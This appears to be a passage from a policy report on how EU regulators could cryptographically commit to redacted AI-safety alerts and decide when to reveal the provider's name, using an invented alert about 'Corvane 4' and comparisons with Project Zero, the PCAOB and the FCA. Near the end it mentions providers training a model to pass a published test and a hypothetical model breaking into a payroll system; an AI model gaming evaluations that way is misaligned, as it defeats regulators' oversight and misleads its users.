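SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens) is an existing technical standard that lets the holder of a digital credential reveal some fields and withhold others, for example to prove a date of birth without showing an address. The issuer hashes each field together with its label and a separate salt, then signs the list of resulting codes. The EU's digital identity wallets support this format, so the Commission would not need to design its own. The standard also lets the issuer add decoy codes to hide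 the number of fields, but the panel should usually avoid these because readers ought to know how much is being withheld.

Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could show that the hidden number of failures lies between 20 and 50 without revealing the number itself. That would stop a drafter from publishing a false range. But it is harder to set up than a simple hash, and readers would still have to trust that the panel counted correctly.

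### Proving when the text existed

A commitment proves only that the text existed by the time the code was public. If the public version appears two months after the alert, officials could have rewritten the alert before then. To rule that out, the Secretariat could obtain a trusted timestamp on the day the panel submits the alert. It would send the code, but not the text, to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. EU law presumes that a "qualified" timestamp, which comes from a supervised provider, shows the correct time and that the data have not changed since.

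With a timestamp alone, the Secretariat could prepare 12 alerts, each accusing a different provider, and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Printing one code in the public version prevents this, because only one of those texts will match it. Publishing the code on the day of submission would be safer still, but would reveal that the panel had sent an alert.

If the panel later corrects the alert through the AI Office's secure interface, the Secretariat should publish a second dated code and keep the first one online. Readers would then know that the alert had changed, even if they couldn't yet see the correction.

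### What a commitment cannot prove

A commitment proves only that the text did not change. If the panel had miscounted the failures or invented them, the codes would still match. A commitment also does not force the Commission to reveal anything. If the Secretariat loses the salt, nobody can check the code, so it should keep copies of the salt in at least two secure places.

Commitments can also make a leak more damaging. If an insider tells a journalist that the model is Corvane 4, the Commission can refuse to comment and leave some doubt, unless the insider also provides the salt, which lets the journalist prove it. The Commission should therefore give the salt to fewer people than the name. The independent reader needs to confirm that the full version matches the published code, since officials could otherwise show a more flattering copy. The reader can do this on the AI Office's computer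 without taking the salt away.

By early December 2026, no AI regulator appeared to have published a cryptographic commitment to a redacted warning or report, and the AI Act does not require one. Security researchers, however, sometimes publish the hash of a report about a software flaw while the manufacturer fixes it, so that they can later prove what they had found.

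## When to restore the name

Even with a commitment in place, officials might withhold a name because the AI Office is about to demand documents, and still be withholding it two years later because nobody has reopened the file. To prevent that, the public version should give a date by which the Commission will decide again and list the events that would prompt an earlier decision.

Three organisations have dealt with similar problems. Google's Project Zero names the company almost at once but holds back the details. The US audit regulator keeps some of its criticisms private for a year so that firms can improve. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority usually describes the problem without naming the company.

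### Project Zero names the company first

Project Zero looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It sends each vendor a technical report and gives it 90 days to fix the flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out, which gives users time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway, though it may wait up to 14 more days for a fix that is nearly ready. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

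In July 2025 the team began naming vendors much earlier, about a week after reporting a flaw. It now publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline at that point, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that many flaws are in components such as chip drivers, which other companies build into their products. Those companies can be slow to pass on a fix, and an early notice gives them a reason to ask for it. A business that has built software on another company's model is in much the same position.

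The evidence for deadlines is fairly good. Before they set deadlines, Google's researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish, and many fixes took over six months. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. These are Google's own figures, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons too. But Google has made only 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases, so vendors have little reason to expect one.

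The evidence for early naming is much weaker. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes 46 flaws from 2026 that had reached the 90-day mark by 3 November. Vendors had fixed or otherwise closed 37 of them (about 80%) in time, compared with about 85% in the earlier period. The products differ, so early naming may not have slowed repairs, but there is no sign that it sped them up. Early naming was mainly meant to get fixes to users sooner, and Google doesn't know when most of the fixes first reached a user's device.

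Naming the provider at a deadline would suit an alert better than naming it early. All complex software has flaws, so news of another one in Android surprises nobody. But news that Northmere AI was the subject of a qualified alert would make headlines, and without details its customers could only guess at the danger.

Project Zero's way of handling disputes is also worth copying. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes the details with its assessment of the vendor's answer. A provider that disputes an alert should be able to add its reply, but not to delay the date when the name is restored.

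### The audit regulator allows a year for repairs

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. Its public reports name the audit firm but refer to the audited companies by letters. In a 2020 speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, board member J. Robert Brown objected that a company's audit committee, which oversees its auditor, might never learn that inspectors had found the company's audit deficient. He thought naming the companies would do them little harm, because a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts are wrong.

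One of his compromises was to list every company whose audit the inspectors had examined, without linking the deficiencies to particular companies. The panel could do the same with the models it tests, if the list covered enough providers.

The PCAOB sets no date for restoring those names, but a firm has a deadline for addressing the board's criticisms of its quality controls, such as how it supervises its auditors. By law, these criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes the steps. The firm submits evidence of its changes, the staff assess it, and the board decides. If the board isn't satisfied, the firm has 30 days to request a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. Unless the SEC overturns the decision,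 the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

The evidence that this threat prompts repair is mixed. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff paper on 34 firms, found that firms were far more likely to satisfy the board on a first criticism than on a repeated one. But it did not compare these firms with firms that faced no threat of publication. A firm can also satisfy the board without doing better audits, since a strong repair programme can pass even if later inspections find the same fault. The criticisms seem to concern real problems, because *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* linked failure to repair them with worse audits.

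Some firms have tolerated publication for years. In February 2025 the PCAOB criticised Deloitte's controls on its staff's financial interests for the fourth inspection year in a row, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues*. The criticism came from 2021 inspections, so the public waited more than three years for it despite the 12-month limit.

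Publication may also matter less to large firms than one would expect. *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* found that clients seemed to know about the criticisms before the PCAOB released them. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) reported that the number of published criticisms influenced small firms' decisions to give up their registration. An AI provider might likewise withdraw a model from the EU instead of fixing it.

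A private process also makes good news hard to believe. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that chance can't explain the drop, but outsiders can't tell whether the firms improved or the regulator became more lenient. If the Commission withheld a provider's name as a reward for repairing its model, outsiders would have the same doubt unless the Commission published the test results.

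### The British regulator settled for unnamed notices

In 2024 Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed naming firms under investigation whenever it judged this to be in the public interest, instead of only in exceptional circumstances. It argued that publicity would warn consumers, encourage witnesses to come forward and show other firms what to avoid. Opponents answered that an investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, that many end without action, and that customers might leave long before the FCA cleared a firm. They suggested a regular summary of trends as a more proportionate way to educate the market, according to Linklaters' *FCA transparency drive delivers first Enforcement Watch publication*.

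Mondaq's *An end to naming and shaming* reports that the FCA dropped the wider plan in 2025 because it lacked broad consensus. The FCA kept the old test for authorised firms, but gained more freedom to name unauthorised businesses, confirm investigations already public, and announce other investigations without naming anyone.

The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 1* (2026) shows that the regulator has used these options cautiously. Between June and December 2025 it opened 12 investigations into authorised firms. It named one firm and announced investigations into two insurers without naming them. By July 2026 it had 11 investigations into possible breaches of its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to look after their customers' interests. The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026) named the firms in two of them.

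The unnamed notices are useful to other firms. Insurers who read that the FCA is investigating a travel policy that had lost some of its features can check their own policies. But some descriptions in the newsletter would be easy to trace. One concerns a claims company that specialised in spray foam insulation, was ordered to stop work and later gave up its authorisation. The FCA almost always publishes such orders, so a reader could probably find the company's name.

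The FCA named the other two firms, which handled claims over car finance, so that their existing customers could consider their options. One of them, The Claims Protection Agency, had already stopped taking new customers. The FCA told the firm on 1 September 2025 that it planned to announce the investigation, but the firm went to court, and the FCA did not make the announcement until 2 January 2026. The court accepted that publicity might harm the firm, but found that protecting consumers mattered more.

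### Events that could end the secrecy

There is a good case for naming a provider even after it repairs its model, because customers may have suffered harm earlier, as the FCA feared in its car finance cases. A company that used Corvane 4 in the autumn needs to check whether its payroll system used the model, and anyone who downloaded an open-weight model needs to know that the old copy still has the fault. Withholding the name would reward the repair and spare the provider embarrassment over a problem it has fixed. But a provider that expected to be named would still have a reason to hurry, because "Northmere repaired its model" is a better headline for it than "Northmere missed the deadline".

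The AI Office should confirm the repair with new scenarios, since a provider could train its model to pass the published test. If the model didn't fail once in 200 runs, its true failure rate would probably be below 1.5%.

When the AI Office acts on an alert, the Commission takes over responsibility for the accusation. But a demand for documents may lead to no further action, so it is a weak reason to publish a name. Opening proceedings is a stronger reason, although the provider has not yet seen the case against it. A cautious Commission could wait for the provider to reply to its preliminary findings. The Commission's 2026 rules give the provider at least 21 days to do so. If the Commission orders a widely used model off the market, it can hardly keep the name secret.

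An alert can also end without any measures. The AI Office closes an alert when it decides not to act, perhaps because other cases are more urgent, and the panel withdraws an alert it no longer supports. In both cases, the name should remain unpublished unless the provider agrees. Naming the provider after a closure would let outsiders judge whether the office had been too lenient, but it would also leave the provider accused with no later decision to clear it, which is the unfairness at issue in *Pergan*. The office should reconsider a closed alert if it relied on false information when closing the alert or if the risk has changed, which are also grounds for reopening formal proceedings.

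After a leak, continued secrecy may fuel rumours more than it protects the provider. According to the National Law Review, the FCA can confirm an investigation that the firm, the press or another regulator has already made public. The Commission should be more cautious, because confirming correct guesses would encourage more guessing. It should confirm a name only if the provider has announced it or the leaked material proves it, for example because it includes the salt that opens the commitment.

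Immediate danger is the best reason to name a model, if the Commission has the legal power to do so and users can protect themselves once they know the name. The main objection is that urgent warnings often rest on limited evidence, so the Commission should describe the danger as suspected. It should also prepare for a court challenge, because a four-month delay like the FCA's could outlast the emergency.

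A fixed period is most useful when nothing else happens. It stops a slow or reluctant office from keeping the name secret by default, and it gives the provider a date to work towards. But a suspicion doesn't become more likely to be true as time passes, so the deadline shouldn't trigger naming automatically. Instead, the Commission should have to publish either the name, with the evidence and the provider's reply, or its reason for waiting and a new date. Ninety days is a better starting point than the PCAOB's year, because a provider may well replace a model within a year.

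### A timeline for the invented alert

If the AI Office receives the complete alert about Corvane 4 on 11 January 2027, its two-week deadline is 25 January. The 90 days should start when Northmere learns of the alert, since it can't repair a fault it doesn't know about.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The AI Office receives the alert | Nothing |
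| 25 January | The office decides to demand Northmere's test logs | Nothing |
| 26 January | Northmere receives the demand and the alert's factual claims | The public version, with 26 April as the date for a decision on the name |
| 16 February | Northmere's 21 days to reply end | No change |
| 15 March | Northmere releases a repair, and the office confirms that it works | No change, because readers could match a notice about the repair to Northmere's new release |
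| 14 April | Thirty days have passed since the repair | The name, the exact results, the repair and Northmere's reply |
| 26 April | If there has been no repair, the 90 days end | The name and Northmere's reply, or a reason for waiting and a new date |
| 10 May | If Northmere promised a repair within 14 days, the extension ends | The name and Northmere's reply |

The AI Office should not publish the name on any of these dates until it has reproduced the failure itself and the Commission has confirmed that there is a legal basis for publication.

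An emergency would change the dates. If a business reported on 3 February that Corvane 4 had broken into its real payroll system, the Commission could give Northmere seven days' notice and publish a named warning on 10 February. If the AI Office instead closed the alert on 25 January, the public version would report the closure and leave out the name.

Ninety days is a long time for customers to ignore the precautions in the public version, so the text should begin with them.

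If Northmere goes to court to keep its name out of the alert, the Commission could leave the unnamed version online and explain the delay. Similarly, when the SEC reviews a disputed inspection report, the PCAOB publishes a redacted version in the meantime unless the SEC orders otherwise, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Before restoring the name, the drafter has to check again whether the text could expose anyone else. For example, "A hospital reported the failure" identifies nobody while the provider is unknown, but if only one or two hospitals use the model, naming it may reveal which hospital made the report.

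### Correcting the record

The AI Office's own tests may show that the panel was wrong. If the office counted fewer than 10 failures in 200 runs, the alert would meet its condition for withdrawal. If the office counted 10 to 19, the panel should keep the alert but lower the published range, because the danger would be real but smaller than the panel had reported.

The office has to test the same version of Corvane 4 that the panel tested in October. Otherwise Northmere could quietly repair the model and make an accurate alert look false. Under the 2026 rules, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights and make the provider switch off logging that would reveal the test.

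A correction should appear in the same place as the alert and go to everyone who received it. The Commission should keep the original online, marked as withdrawn, with the date and the reason. If it deleted the page, copies would remain on news sites that might never mention the mistake. The FCA may remove a firm's restrictions from its public register once the firm has resolved the problem. That is fair to the firm, but it makes the history harder for later customers to find.

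If the panel withdraws an alert that never named the provider, the Commission can't publicly clear that provider without revealing that it was a suspect. But it can clear every provider at once by saying, "The panel has withdrawn this alert because its test was faulty. The alert is not evidence against any provider." That is enough if nobody has guessed the name. If some customers have, the Commission could give Northmere a signed letter confirming that the alert concerned its model and that the panel has withdrawn it. Northmere could publish the letter or show it only to worried customers.

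A wrongly blamed competitor is harder to help while the alert is still in effect. If the Commission cleared that competitor, fewer providers would remain under suspicion, and they would soon ask to be cleared too. The Commission can instead say that the published details fit all 12 providers and don't point to any one of them.

If the competitor keeps losing customers, the Commission should decide sooner whether to restore the name, because naming Northmere would clear the other 11. It could then state that the alert never concerned the competitor, but it should ask the competitor first, since a denial can spread a rumour to people who hadn't heard it.

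If the Commission has named a provider and the alert proves wrong, it should retract the accusation as prominently as it made it. The provider could also sue the EU for damages, but it would have to prove that a sufficiently serious breach of the law caused its losses.

The Commission could also keep a public list of published alerts, showing whether each is open, closed, corrected or withdrawn, and when the next decision on the name is due. The list should explain these labels, including that "closed" means only that the AI Office took no measures, because many readers would otherwise assume that the model was safe. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* makes a similar clarification, stressing that publishing a criticism is a judgment on the firm's efforts over 12 months, not on the firm as a whole.
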